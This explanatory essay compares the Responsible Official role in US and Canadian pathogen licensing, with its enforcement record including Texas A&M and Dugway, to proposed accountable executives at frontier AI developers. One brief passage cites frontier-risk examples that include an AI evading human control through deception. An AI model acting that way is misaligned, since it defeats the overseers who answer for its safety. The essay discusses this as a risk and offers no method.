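# Named responsible officials in pathogen licensing and proposed accountable executives for frontier AI

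## What it means to name a responsible person

A named responsible person is someone an organisation must identify, under a law, licence or policy, as answerable for its compliance with safety rules. US rules require one at every laboratory registered to hold the most dangerous pathogens, and Canadian law requires two at licensed laboratories. Legislators and researchers have proposed a similar role at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually an accountable executive, meaning a named responsible person in senior management.

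The effect of legally requiring a company to name one person who answers for safety depends on the powers and liabilities that come with the role. These are rarely clear from the job title alone. Some laws require little more than a contact detail, while others give the person a say over budgets and staff, or expose them to a criminal conviction.

### Pathogen licences and frontier developers

A pathogen licence is a government's permission to possess or work with a listed disease-causing organism, subject to conditions. In England, the *Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008* prohibits anyone, with a few exceptions, from possessing the most tightly controlled animal pathogens without a licence from the Secretary of State. It also prohibits breaching a condition of the licence. The government may amend, suspend or revoke the licence in writing at any time.

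The US equivalent is a certificate of registration. The rules are in *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), part of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). They cover select agents, which are US-listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health, such as Ebola virus and ricin. A certificate lasts up to three years and covers specific agents, specific activities and one physical location. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no other overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties. Most of what governs American laboratories is guidance or a condition of grant money.

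A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data, which people can adapt to many tasks) whose possible capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Legislators have mostly used measurable thresholds instead. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that US bills often set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training, the cost of training or the company's revenue. Several US laws set it at more than 10^26 training operations.

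### How AI policy came to borrow from laboratories

The comparison between the two fields goes back at least to 2023, and it arrived by two routes.

In the debate over licensing, Anderljung and colleagues started from the ordinary kind of licence, which a company needs before it sells a product such as a new drug. They argued that for frontier AI this could come too late, because somebody might steal or leak a model before its release, and developers use models internally and test them on small groups well before launch. So they looked for the less common fields in which a government also approves the development stage. Their two American examples were experimental aircraft and the select agent programme. From the programme they drew registration, handling rules, security checks on people and inspections. They argued that licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities, and that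 it might have overburdened the developers of the models that existed in 2023.

Their list leaves out the Responsible Official (RO), the one person at a registered US laboratory with the authority and responsibility to ensure compliance. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which also cites the select agent programme as a precedent, comes a little closer by mentioning that registered organisations must disclose contact information for a "responsible entity". That is still a weak description of a rule that requires a person with authority inside the organisation. Both papers apply the idea of a register to AI without including an equivalent of the RO.

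Pathogen licensing is not the only model for licensing AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) collects the early calls for AI licensing, all of which proposed some check before deployment. They include Senate testimony from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes tiered licences with requirements that rise with a system's capability, from simple notification to quantitative safety guarantees. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) bases its case for licensing on the US regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power.

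The other route was company policy. In September 2023 the AI developer Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI safety levels modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. The Congressional Research Service describes four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work on open benches with organisms that do not usually make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for agents that often kill and for which no vaccine or treatment exists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the AI safety levels.

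Biosafety levels come from guidance, and each institution chooses the level for its own project after a risk assessment. A company that grades its own models on its own scale has therefore copied the self-governed part of laboratory safety. The responsible official belongs to the part overseen by a regulator, which can withdraw the certificate.

The analogy between the two roles is limited because an AI model is harder for the responsible person to inspect than a freezer of pathogens. An RO works from a published list of organisms, at a single site where the rules require a physical presence. Anderljung and colleagues stressed that dangerous capabilities in AI models can appear unexpectedly and escape detection. A model is also a file that can be stored in several data centres at once.

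CSIS describes a political shift between 2023, when OpenAI openly argued for licensing, and mid-2026, by which time the heavier state bills had failed and lighter ones had become law. The approaches it compared all require developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks and reduce them. Naming a responsible individual is not one of these shared requirements. A legislature could still require this without licensing, by attaching an executive's name to a published safety framework, and some of the US bills on frontier AI try versions of this.

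### Contact, monitor, authority, punishment

People who call for "a responsible person" may have any of four things in mind, and laboratory law has an example of each.

Since March 2026, an organisation that wants a Canadian pathogen licence has had to designate a licence holder representative. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Roles and responsibilities of individuals associated with a Pathogen and Toxin Licence* (2026) describes this person as the administrative point of contact. The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) also allows the representative to use any of the licence holder's powers, but does not specify how senior the representative must be, so the role could go to a vice-president or a junior administrator.

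A duty to monitor means watching and reporting. Canada's biological safety officer (BSO), whom every applicant must also designate, carries out internal inspections and audits. If someone breaks the rules and does not correct the problem after a warning, the BSO must tell the licence holder in writing. The Public Health Agency of Canada mentions one power that goes with the job, the power to demand records. The licence holder decides what happens after the written report.

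The US rules try to give the RO authority to act. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* explains that the regulator expects the RO to be senior enough that staff recognise their authority, to have access to top management, and to be able to make or influence budget decisions, so that containment equipment gets repaired. Some of this wording guarantees little power. An RO who can offer "direct input" on operations has less power than one who can shut a room, and "influence" over a budget can mean only the ability to make requests.

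Being personally punishable means that the law can convict, fine or ban the individual. Under the *Public Health etc. (Scotland) Act 2008*, the director of a diagnostic laboratory commits an offence by failing, without reasonable excuse, to report certain organisms to the authorities. This duty comes with the post and requires no nomination form.

A role can have any combination of these four, and the combination matters more than the title. A BSO may be able to see all the work but have no power to stop any of it. The worst combination for the individual is punishment without authority, because the organisation can then blame them for a failure they had no means of preventing.

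### Punishing the organisation and punishing the person

Entity liability is punishment that falls on the organisation, such as a fine or the loss of a licence. In July 2014 prosecutors took the Pirbright Institute, a British reference centre for foot and mouth disease, to court over failures in its disease containment controls during repeated experiments. The institute itself was the defendant, according to *Pascal Bates prosecutes Pirbright Institute for foot and mouth disease controls failures* (2014), an account from the prosecuting barrister's chambers, 6 Pump Court.

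Personal liability means that an individual can be fined, banned from a role or imprisoned, even if nobody named that person in advance. British statutes commonly contain a clause like the one in *The Zoonoses (Monitoring) (England) Regulations 2007* (2007), which makes an officer guilty too if the organisation commits an offence with that officer's consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. Canada's Act covers directors and officers who directed, authorised, assented to, acquiesced in or took part in the offence. It does not mention neglect, so a manager who never checked what was happening may be harder to convict there than in Britain.

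Naming someone and making someone liable are separate steps, and a law can take either one alone. Naming a person also does not relieve the organisation of its obligations. Canada's Act explicitly provides that designating a BSO does not limit the obligations of the licence holder or anyone else.

Many of these offences have a due diligence defence, under which the accused avoids conviction by proving that they took all proper care to prevent the offence. In Scotland, both the laboratory director and the employer can use it. Because the burden of proof is on the accused, managers have a reason to keep inspection reports, warnings and refused budget requests. Under the version of Canadian law that came into force in March 2026, the defence is not available to people who release a pathogen intentionally, show reckless disregard for the safety of others, or breach the section on false or misleading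 information.

That last exclusion is the closest these laboratory laws come to certification, a signed statement by a named officer that the organisation complies, with a penalty if it is false. With certification, a prosecutor does not need to trace a failure through several departments to the person at fault, because the signature already identifies someone. The remaining questions are whether the statement was true and what the signer knew.

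### The problem of many hands

Lawmakers want a named person because large organisations easily lose track of who is at fault. Ethicists use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where many people contribute to a failure and no one answers for it. In a hypothetical laboratory, a filter fails and a virus escapes. A technician had logged an odd pressure reading, the maintenance manager had asked for a new filter, the finance office had postponed the purchase until the next quarter, and the lead scientist had assumed that someone else was responsible for the building. Each can reasonably explain their own part, and none of them decided to release a virus.

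AI companies have the same problem. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes engineers who see their job as the quality and safety of a particular product, and managers who see theirs as revenue and duty to the company, so neither group sees wider harms as its job. The engineers closest to the design may also have little influence over what the company does with it. The paper proposes a concrete division of labour. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adds that the work passes through a long pipeline of design, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring, and often relies on openly available tools that other companies built for general use, so some of the people who contribute to a system work outside the company.

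Entity liability deals with part of this. In Canada, a prosecutor can prove an offence against a laboratory by showing that an employee committed it in the course of the job, even if nobody identifies the employee. The laboratory can avoid liability by proving that it neither knew of the offence nor consented to it, and that it took all due care. But a fine on an organisation does not penalise the people who made the decisions. Clauses on consent, connivance or neglect can make those people liable, but they require an investigation after the event into who knew what, which is hard when many people were involved.

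Naming someone in advance assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. The Federal Select Agent Program allows a laboratory only one Responsible Official (RO) at a time, with an approved alternate who takes over in the RO's absence. The RO may delegate tasks but remains responsible for them. In the imaginary laboratory, the RO would have been responsible for both the pressure reading and the postponed purchase from the first day. It is disputed whether this makes people more careful or only supplies a scapegoat.

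Naming a responsible person does not solve the related problem of the "responsibility gap", which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses. Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for machines that behave in ways their makers could neither foresee nor control. The problem of many hands is how to pick one person when many had some control, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody had enough. A law can still name an executive in that situation, but the executive would have no means of preventing the harm, and a due diligence defence would probably succeed. How much a named person can do for frontier AI therefore depends partly on how well developers can predict and control what they build.

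### Five questions for every case

Pathogen rules, bank regulation and AI laws use different titles for their named people. The same five questions make them comparable.

1. Who chooses the person, and who approves the choice? A US laboratory picks its RO, but the government must approve that individual after a security check. A Canadian applicant picks its own BSO from among people who meet the qualifications in the regulations.
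2. What can the person order or stop? Reading records, advising on a budget and halting an experiment are very different powers.
3. What protects the person from their employer? The named individual usually draws a salary from the organisation they are supposed to restrain. Canada forbids anyone working under a licence to obstruct the BSO, which is useful, but it is not the same as protection from dismissal.
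4. What personal sanction exists? It may be a fine, a ban, prison or nothing at all, and a due diligence defence may soften it.
5. Has anyone used it? Penalties on paper can sit idle for years. The Pirbright case was the first prosecution under an Order that had been in force since April 2008.

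## The Responsible Official in the US select agent rules

Three US regulations with nearly identical wording create the role of Responsible Official. 42 CFR 73.9 covers agents that threaten people, 7 CFR 331.9 covers plant diseases, and 9 CFR 121.9 covers animal diseases. The plant and animal versions, which FindLaw and CustomsMobile reproduce, open with the same list of duties as 42 CFR 73.9.

There are three sets of select agent regulations because Congress divided the work between the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which acts through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Department of Agriculture, which acts through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The two agencies make up the Federal Select Agent Program. Some agents, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, fall under both.

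### From the anthrax attacks to the current text

The select agent programme began with the Antiterrorism Act of 1996, according to a timeline in *Regulation of Select Agents and Toxins in the U.S.* by Bane (2015), a CDC official. The present system followed the anthrax attacks of October 2001. Its legal basis is Title II of the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which the President signed on 12 June 2002 (APHIS, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002*, 2005). The interim rules of December 2002 mention the anthrax attacks in their account of the Act (Federal Register, 2002). This origin helps to explain why the government vets a Responsible Official for security but asks for almost no proof of skill.

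The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsible Official* (2005) set out the first settled version of the job, which was short. It required the RO to pass a security check, know the rules, have authority and responsibility to act for the entity (the registered university, company or agency), ensure compliance, and have every laboratory inspected once a year. The RO also had to report any select agent found in a specimen.

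Amendments in 2012 and 2017 made the list much longer. The 2012 changes followed two presidential orders on laboratory security and created a top category, Tier 1, for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and mass casualties, including anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola. The 2017 changes dealt with inactivation, which means killing a pathogen so that laboratories can handle the remains as harmless material (APHIS, 2017).

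| Subject | 2005 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | No duty | Be physically present at the entity and respond to incidents in good time |
| Annual inspections | Cover each laboratory; record results; correct deficiencies | Cover each registered space; record results; correct deficiencies and record the corrections |
| Anonymous reporting | No duty | Make sure staff have the hotline numbers of two federal inspectors general |
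| Failed inactivation | No duty | Investigate, and report at once if the cause is unclear or the material has moved elsewhere |
| Inactivation procedures | No duty | Review every year, and after a failure or a change of lead scientist or method |
| Alternate official | "May act" for an absent RO | "Acts" for an absent RO |

The Responsible Official's numbered duties have increased from five to nine, but the clause on the official's authority has the same wording as in 2005.

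HHS first proposed that the RO's main workplace be close to the registered site, which drew objections. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) describes one commenter's argument that the RO is frequently a senior university administrator, such as a vice president for research, who often could not work from the laboratory site. The commenter thought that requiring a second RO on site would only add bureaucracy. HHS kept the physical-presence duty but made it more workable. The RO must be on the campus, but not in every building that contains a registered laboratory, and there is no fixed response time.

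The commenter had identified a real difficulty. The rule requires one person to have both authority and proximity to the freezers, but people with power over budgets and careers tend to work far from them, and those who are near them every day tend to be more junior.

### Who can hold the job

According to *Responsible Official/Alternate Responsible Official Roles and Responsibilities* (2023), a set of training slides from the Federal Select Agent Program, the security check on a prospective RO is an electronic records check by the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group. New candidates submit a form, photo identification and fingerprints for the check. HHS or APHIS then decides whether to approve the person.

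Everyone who handles select agents goes through the same check, and approval lasts three years at most. The check looks for people whom criminal law bars from having the agents, and for suspected links to terrorism, violent organisations or foreign powers. At private companies, it also covers managers who control the agents or the people who use them, so an RO's own boss may need approval. Public universities and government agencies are exempt from the requirement to check these managers.

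None of this measures whether a candidate understands containment or has any standing in the organisation. HHS once proposed requiring every RO to have appropriate training or expertise, but dropped this in 2012 because the possible kinds of training were too varied to put into a regulation. It continued to judge ROs by how well they implement the rules. ROs must still be "familiar" with the regulations. The Federal Select Agent Program interprets this broadly in its manual for ROs, which says they should understand the laboratory's work well enough to make management decisions about security, containment and emergencies.

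Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2017), a person can be RO at only one entity. The limit follows from the RO's duty to be physically present. It is also consistent with the clause under which a certificate of registration covers a room, a building or a group of buildings where the RO "will be able to perform the responsibilities". A campus too large for one person to oversee would therefore need more than one certificate.

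An alternate who stands in for the RO must have the same "authority and control". HHS said in 2012 that a consultant could not fill the post because an outsider would have neither the institutional authority nor the responsibility. Consultants may still help an RO with the work.

### What the RO can decide, and what the RO can hand on

The rules define the RO's authority loosely. The operative clause requires "authority and responsibility to act on behalf of the entity", while the definitions section refers to "authority and control to ensure compliance", which sounds stronger. HHS explained in 2012 that it wanted someone who could act on the organisation's behalf, not just advise it. Canada asks much less of its biological safety officer, who mainly monitors and reports.

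The Federal Select Agent Program requires the employer to give the Responsible Official (RO) enough authority to manage security, containment and emergency response. The RO's "direct input" covers personnel and facilities as well as operations. Any committees that review the institution's select agent work should help the RO without limiting the RO's authority. This is a demanding standard in a university, where committees have a large say in research.

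Some of the RO's strongest powers come from filing applications. Before a laboratory adds an agent, starts a new activity with one or changes key staff, the RO must apply to amend the certificate and the government must approve the change. A scientist who wants to expand a project lawfully therefore needs the RO's cooperation. Scientists also need the RO's help to get a faster security check or temporary access at another registered laboratory.

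For Tier 1 agents, the RO has one outright power to grant or refuse permission. Outside normal business hours, only people whom the RO or the RO's designee has specifically approved may enter the laboratory and storage areas. The eCFR text contains no equally direct power over what happens during business hours.

According to the Federal Select Agent Program, other people may draft the risk assessments and the security, biosafety and incident plans, train the staff and keep the records. Only an approved alternate may take over the RO's role. According to the 2023 training slides, the RO remains responsible and must know about and answer for every submission to the regulator, so simply signing whatever a deputy prepares is not enough.

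In 2012, some commenters asked for something closer to shared responsibility, in which alternates at remote sites would take on the day-to-day role there. HHS refused. It replied that the RO could have as many assistants as necessary, but that it believed one identified person would produce better compliance than several people sharing the duty. HHS gave no evidence for this belief, which is the central argument for naming a responsible person.

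### An employee told to "ensure" compliance

The duty to "ensure" compliance demands a lot of a salaried employee. The law places many of the underlying duties on the entity, which must write and implement security, biosafety and incident response plans and train its staff. The RO must make sure that all this happens, but can do so only if other people spend money and change how they work.

Good figures on ROs' seniority, workload and budgets are scarce. The commenter's remark about vice presidents in 2012 suggests that some ROs are very senior, but the rules don't require this, and a biosafety manager can hold the post if the employer grants the authority. A vice president can give orders to a professor but would depend on deputies to know what is happening in the laboratory. A biosafety manager would know the laboratories but may ultimately report to the people whose laboratories need inspecting.

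The regulator seems aware of the problem. The July 2023 training session included a poll with the question "Do you have the authority to act on behalf of the entity?" and another on whether the entity's staff supported the RO in ensuring compliance. The slides do not include the answers, and the poll may have been only a teaching device. Still, the rule requires ROs to have this authority, and the regulator would have little reason to ask about it if it were confident that they all did.

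The annual inspections raise a different doubt, because the RO inspects, or has colleagues inspect, a programme that the RO runs. The HHS inspector general reviewed these inspections and concluded, in the words of the report's title, that entities "generally met" the requirements but that CDC could do more to make the inspections effective. It recommended that CDC specify how broad and deep they should be. A 2019 policy did so, and CDC (2024) later proposed adding it to the regulations. Each inspection would have to establish whether the biosafety, security and incident plans work in practice and whether everyone with access has had the right training.

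An RO also cannot answer for material that nobody knows about. Since 2003 the programme has received at least 100 reports from organisations that discovered select agents they were not registered to hold. Many of the samples came from the studies of people who had since left, and some carried obsolete names. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) notes that both registered and unregistered organisations still submit such reports, so having an RO does not rule out forgotten samples.

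The weakest part of the arrangement is that the regulations don't prohibit employers from retaliating against ROs or the staff who report to them. The nearest substitute is two inspector general hotlines that take anonymous reports. Anonymity probably protects technicians better than the RO, because an entity has only one RO and managers could often guess who called. An RO who lost their job after making a complaint would have to seek help under other laws.

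The employer can also replace the RO. If the RO leaves, the entity must notify the regulator immediately, and it may keep working with its select agents only if it appoints another person who has passed the security check. These requirements give the regulator a chance to ask questions, but they do not give the RO job security, because the entity need not explain the departure and may already have an approved alternate.

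Recent reform proposals left these gaps open. The Federal Select Agent Program's summary, *HHS/USDA Notices of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), covers the content of internal inspections and who may serve at more than one entity. APHIS also proposed letting lead scientists, as well as the RO, revise inactivation procedures, which would slightly reduce the RO's work. The summary includes no protection from dismissal and no power to stop work.

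Even the modest changes stalled, at least at HHS. In December 2024, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) updated the list of agents and left the other changes to a separate regulatory action. As of August 2026, the one-entity limit was still a policy and not part of the human-health regulation.

### When the RO is overruled

Suppose the RO at a state university is its biosafety manager. She learns from a technician that a senior professor, who brings in large grants, has begun to transfer a drug-resistance trait into plague bacteria. The professor does not have approval from the HHS Secretary, which such an experiment needs in advance if the species is not known to acquire the trait naturally and the result could make the disease harder to control.

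People with access to select agents must immediately tell the Responsible Official (RO) about lost keys, suspicious people or activities, thefts, releases and signs of tampering with the records. An unapproved experiment is covered only if somebody considers it suspicious, so the RO is lucky that the technician spoke up. A junior employee might easily assume that a famous professor had dealt with the paperwork.

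No clause in the eCFR text expressly lets a Responsible Official (RO) halt an experiment. An RO at a university has to infer that power from her duty to ensure compliance and her authority to act for the university. When she tells a professor to stop, she is therefore speaking for the university. Whether he listens will depend on how clearly the university has backed her in the past.

Her more specific powers are of limited help. Plague is a Tier 1 agent, so she can withdraw his permission to enter the laboratory at night and at weekends. She can refuse to apply for an amendment that would add the new work to the certificate. She cannot stop him from asking HHS to approve the experiment, because the rules allow an individual to make that request.

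If the university ends the researcher's access altogether, the Responsible Official must immediately notify CDC or APHIS and give the reasons. If he simply agrees to stop, the university still cannot store the new strain without approval, because the rules also prohibit unapproved possession of the products of such an experiment.

Whether she must tell anyone outside the university depends on what else has happened. If the bacteria escaped their primary containment or someone was at risk of infection, the university must notify CDC or APHIS immediately and send a full report within seven days. If the bacteria were stolen or lost, it must also notify law enforcement. But the regulations do not expressly require an RO to report an experiment just because it was unapproved. This is odd, because laboratories that hold small, otherwise unregulated quantities of certain toxins must report any known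 or suspected violation of federal law related to the toxin.

As first proposed, the 2012 rule would have given the Responsible Official (RO) a clearer duty in the most serious cases. HHS wanted laboratories' security plans to include procedures for the RO to notify the FBI immediately of suspicious activity that might be criminal. Commenters objected that this conflicted with existing FBI guidance and with the role of institutions' own police forces. Under the final text, the plan must describe how the RO will hear about such activity and how the entity will notify the authorities, so the duty to notify falls on the entity rather than the RO. A personal duty to report would have helped an RO under pressure, because she could have told her superiors that the law required her to report.

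If the vice president for research, who outranks her, tells her to let the experiment run until the professor's grant comes up for renewal, her responsibility stays the same. The HHS inspector general can fine individuals as well as institutions, and the rules on ROs contain no exception for someone who followed a superior's instructions.

She could start by recording what she found. If the experiment comes up as a deficiency in an annual inspection, the university must correct it and document both the deficiency and the correction. It must keep the records for three years, and federal inspectors may arrive without notice and copy them. The vice president would find it awkward to explain a written warning with no recorded correction, although an inspector might not see the warning for months.

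If the Responsible Official resigned, the university would have to tell the regulator, but an approved alternate could take over and the work could continue with little interruption. If her own access to the agents also ended, the regulator would be entitled to the reasons, but her successor would write them.

The RO's strongest option is to contact the Federal Select Agent Program herself, openly or through a hotline. HHS can suspend or revoke the university's certificate for breaking the rules, and the university must then immediately stop all use of the agents the order covers. HHS can also limit or revoke the professor's personal access if public health and safety require it, which would let colleagues whose work is in order continue. The university would have 30 days to appeal the loss of its certificate, and the professor 180 days to appeal the loss of his access. The rules provide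 no appeal for an RO who loses her job for contacting the program.

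## Who was punished when US laboratories broke the select agent rules

US regulations allow the government to fine a Responsible Official (RO) personally, but in practice organisations have paid. The HHS inspector general published 17 select agent settlements from 2004 to 2011 and at least six more by the end of 2022. A university, company, institute or laboratory paid each of these 23 settlements. In the two best-known cases, at Texas A&M University and the Army's Dugway Proving Ground, some individuals lost jobs, rank or responsibilities, but none of those losses came from a fine under the select agent rules.

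### What the government can do

Regulations reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Basis for civil money penalties* allow the HHS Office of Inspector General to fine "any person" involved in possessing, using, receiving or transferring select agents in breach of the rules. The basic maximum for each violation is $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for anyone else, usually an organisation. Agencies must raise such limits for inflation every year, and HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) put them at $435,272 and $870,549 from January 2026. An organisation with a dozen violations could therefore be fined more than $10 million.

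Under 42 CFR 1003.920, a penalty may be heavier if the responsible official took part in the violation, knew of it or should have known of it. It may also be heavier if the violation contributed to someone's exposure or to unauthorised access, or if the government had already warned the organisation about similar conduct.

When the organisation pays the fine, the first of these circumstances means that its RO's knowledge can increase the amount. A university that ignores its RO's written warning therefore takes a risk, because the warning proves that the RO knew. This gives an RO a useful argument in a dispute with a senior colleague. It could also tempt a cynical employer to appoint someone who asks few questions, but the words "should have known" reduce that temptation, because an official who must have every registered space inspected once a year will find it hard to plead ignorance. A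 diligent RO should also have noticed most of the violations that a federal inspector could find, so the clause may do little to separate the worst cases from ordinary ones.

The regulator takes other steps before resorting to fines. The mildest responses in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* are a demand for corrections and closer monitoring. A laboratory with many problems can volunteer for a corrective action plan, which gives it longer than the usual 30 days to fix them. An "immediate action" order can stop one activity, one room or one scientist's work. Suspension halts all work at the entity, though it may keep its agents in secure storage. Revocation is for entities unwilling or unable to comply.

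The programme cannot impose the fines itself. It refers cases to the HHS inspector general or to the enforcement arm of the Agriculture Department's APHIS, and suspected crimes to the FBI. Misuse, unauthorised possession and unauthorised transfer of select agents can all lead to criminal penalties, according to a memo from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2015).

The programme also grades examples of violations by severity, and several concern the RO. Those rated "serious" include a failure by the entity and its RO that results in widespread violations, and an employer's failure to give the RO adequate authority. Skipping the annual inspections is rated "moderate", and doing them incompletely is rated "low". The published summaries of the 23 settlements contain no allegation that an employer failed to give its RO adequate authority.

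### What the settlements show

HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins Archive* lists 11 settlements from 2004 to 2007, totaling $887,000. The inspector general's list for 2008 to 2011 adds six totaling $1,265,000, of which Texas A&M paid $1 million. The median payment across the 17 was $50,000.

Many of the cases involved registrations or approvals that should have been obtained before the work began. A Minnesota corporation paid $12,000, the smallest amount, for holding a select agent for 16 months without registering. A Missouri company paid $110,000 over three unauthorised transfers. It had submitted documents indicating that two of the transfers had not yet happened, although it already had the agents. A Wisconsin university paid $40,000 because its researchers had carried out restricted experiments without the required advance approval. The university had reported itself and cooperated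 fully. The Wisconsin case is the closest real one to the hypothetical professor with the drug-resistant plague bacteria, and the inspector general's summary of it does not mention the responsible official or any individual scientist.

The later settlements follow the same pattern. In *Arizona Research University Agreed to Pay $165,000* (2014), the inspector general alleged poor inventory records and inadequate containment. *Florida Laboratory Agreed to Pay $50,000* (2014) concerned a missing select agent that the laboratory had not reported. In two cases from August 2017, laboratories had given access to someone without security approval, whom the government later identified as legally barred from handling select agents. The laboratory in *Utah Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017) paid $250,000, while the one in *Michigan Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select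 Agent Regulations* (2017) paid $55,000 over an almost identically worded allegation. The notices do not explain why the amounts differ.

*Florida Company Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2018) reports that the company paid $100,000 after sending a toxin to an unregistered recipient. The most recent of the 23, *Wisconsin Laboratory Agrees to Pay $30,000* (2022), concerns two people who had access without current security approval.

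In four of the 23 cases, the inspector general alleged a specific failure by the RO.

| Year | Who paid | Amount | What the RO allegedly failed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | South Carolina university | $50,000 | Apply to amend the certificate of registration |
| 2007 | California laboratory | $450,000 | Ensure compliance with shipping and packaging rules, in a case where vials leaked on the way to two other laboratories |
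| 2008 | Texas university | $1,000,000 | Apply to amend the certificate; get approval before aerosol experiments; know the rules and ensure compliance; make sure that the university corrected deficiencies found in annual inspections |
| 2014 | Florida laboratory | $50,000 | Ensure compliance with the select agent rules |

These four payments make up more than half of the $2.8 million total, mostly because of Texas A&M. The organisation made the payment in each case, and the inspector general has not explained why. One likely reason is that the RO acts on behalf of the entity, so the RO's failure is also the entity's, and the entity has more money and a stronger wish to settle and get back to work.

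According to the archived lists, every party that settled had contested the allegations and denied liability, and no judgment or finding of liability followed. So none of those cases produced a ruling on what the duty to "ensure" compliance requires of an individual, or on when a responsible official "should have known" of a violation.

Early audits cast doubt on the value of appointing an RO by itself, since organisations could fill the post and still miss much of what it was for. HHS OIG's *Summary Report on Universities' Compliance With Select Agent Regulations* covered 15 universities. All of them had appointed an RO, but 11 had other controls that did not comply with the regulations. HHS OIG's *Summary Report on State, Local, Private, and Commercial Laboratories' Compliance* covered eight more entities, all of which had an RO and also had controls that did not comply. The audits cannot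 show that ROs made no difference, because they had no comparison group of laboratories without an RO and took place when the rules were still fairly new.

### Texas A&M University

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes fever and flu-like symptoms, while cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne germs. The university later said that the worker was not authorised to handle the agent and that the laboratory was not cleared to do the experiments, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). Federal rules required the university to report the infection to CDC immediately, but it waited a year, as The EDU Ledger's *Federal agencies investigate bioweapons exposure at Texas A&M* reported.

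Two months after the *Brucella* infection, tests suggested that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university did not report this to the regulator either. According to Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again*, the university's biosafety officer responded mainly by telling the co-chairs of its biosafety committee. One of them was the professor responsible for the worker with the unreported *Brucella* infection. This account is the Sunshine Project's own reading of the university's records, and the group was a watchdog with a case to make.

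The Sunshine Project uncovered both incidents through public records requests, and they became public in spring 2007, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). University officials said they had believed they needed to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure, though they accepted that they should have reported the *Brucella* case sooner. Knowing which incidents to report is a basic part of an RO's job.

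CDC ordered the university to stop all select agent work on 30 June 2007 and sent 18 investigators in late July. They found that some experiments lacked approval, that people without clearance had gained access to select agents at least seven times, and that the university had kept poor records of what it had done about problems from earlier inspections. Three vials were missing, which Eddie Davis, the interim president, called an inventory issue in a collection that typically held 35,000 vials. University documents then revealed that a graduate student had accidentally injected her hand with *Brucella* in April 2004, an incident that apparently was not reported to CDC.

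Richard Ewing, the vice president for research, and Brent Mattox, who supervised laboratory inspections in the environmental health and safety department, resigned that summer, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M chief vows to fix biodefense lab problems* (2007). CIDRAP News did not identify either as the RO, so it is unclear whether the person whose failings the inspector general later listed was among those who left. Davis attributed the problems to a lack of expertise in the laboratory.

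The inspector general eventually made 13 allegations, four of them about the responsible official. The affair had started with the failure to report the exposures, but the inspector general attributed that failure to the university, which has the duty to report under the rules.

In February 2008 Texas A&M's new president, Elsa Murano, announced that HHS had accepted her offer to pay a $1 million fine, made so that the biodefence work could restart sooner. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) quoted an official at the inspector general's office who counted over a dozen violations at up to $500,000 each, for a theoretical maximum above $6 million. The university disputed the count, and $1 million was still the largest select agent fine up to that time.

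The stoppage probably mattered more than the fine. Murano put the laboratory's work at about 1% of the university's $570 million annual research spending, or $5.7 million a year. At that rate, the ban had held up more than $3.5 million of research by the time of her announcement, nearly eight months after it began. An RO at such a university could use the risk of suspension to make a strong case to senior managers. The university paid the fine from its research compliance funds, which were meant for preventing violations, so the people involved paid nothing directly.

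The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* reported that Murano, asked whether the university acknowledged the safety breaches, answered, "Essentially, yes." But the formal settlement, like all the others in the archived lists, included a denial of liability. Edward Hammond, former director of the Sunshine Project, doubted that $1 million would deter other institutions and thought the publicity was the heavier penalty.

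### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground is an Army test site in Utah. Its laboratory grew anthrax bacteria, treated the spores with gamma radiation to kill them, and supplied them to other laboratories, which used them to calibrate detectors and develop countermeasures. On 22 May 2015 a private company told CDC that it had found live spores in a shipment from the Army.

Dugway had produced 86 lots of supposedly dead anthrax since 2004, according to the executive summary of the U.S. Army's internal *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). Staff retested the 33 remaining lots and found live spores in 17. Over 12 years, samples from those 17 lots had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The concentrations were low and nobody fell ill.

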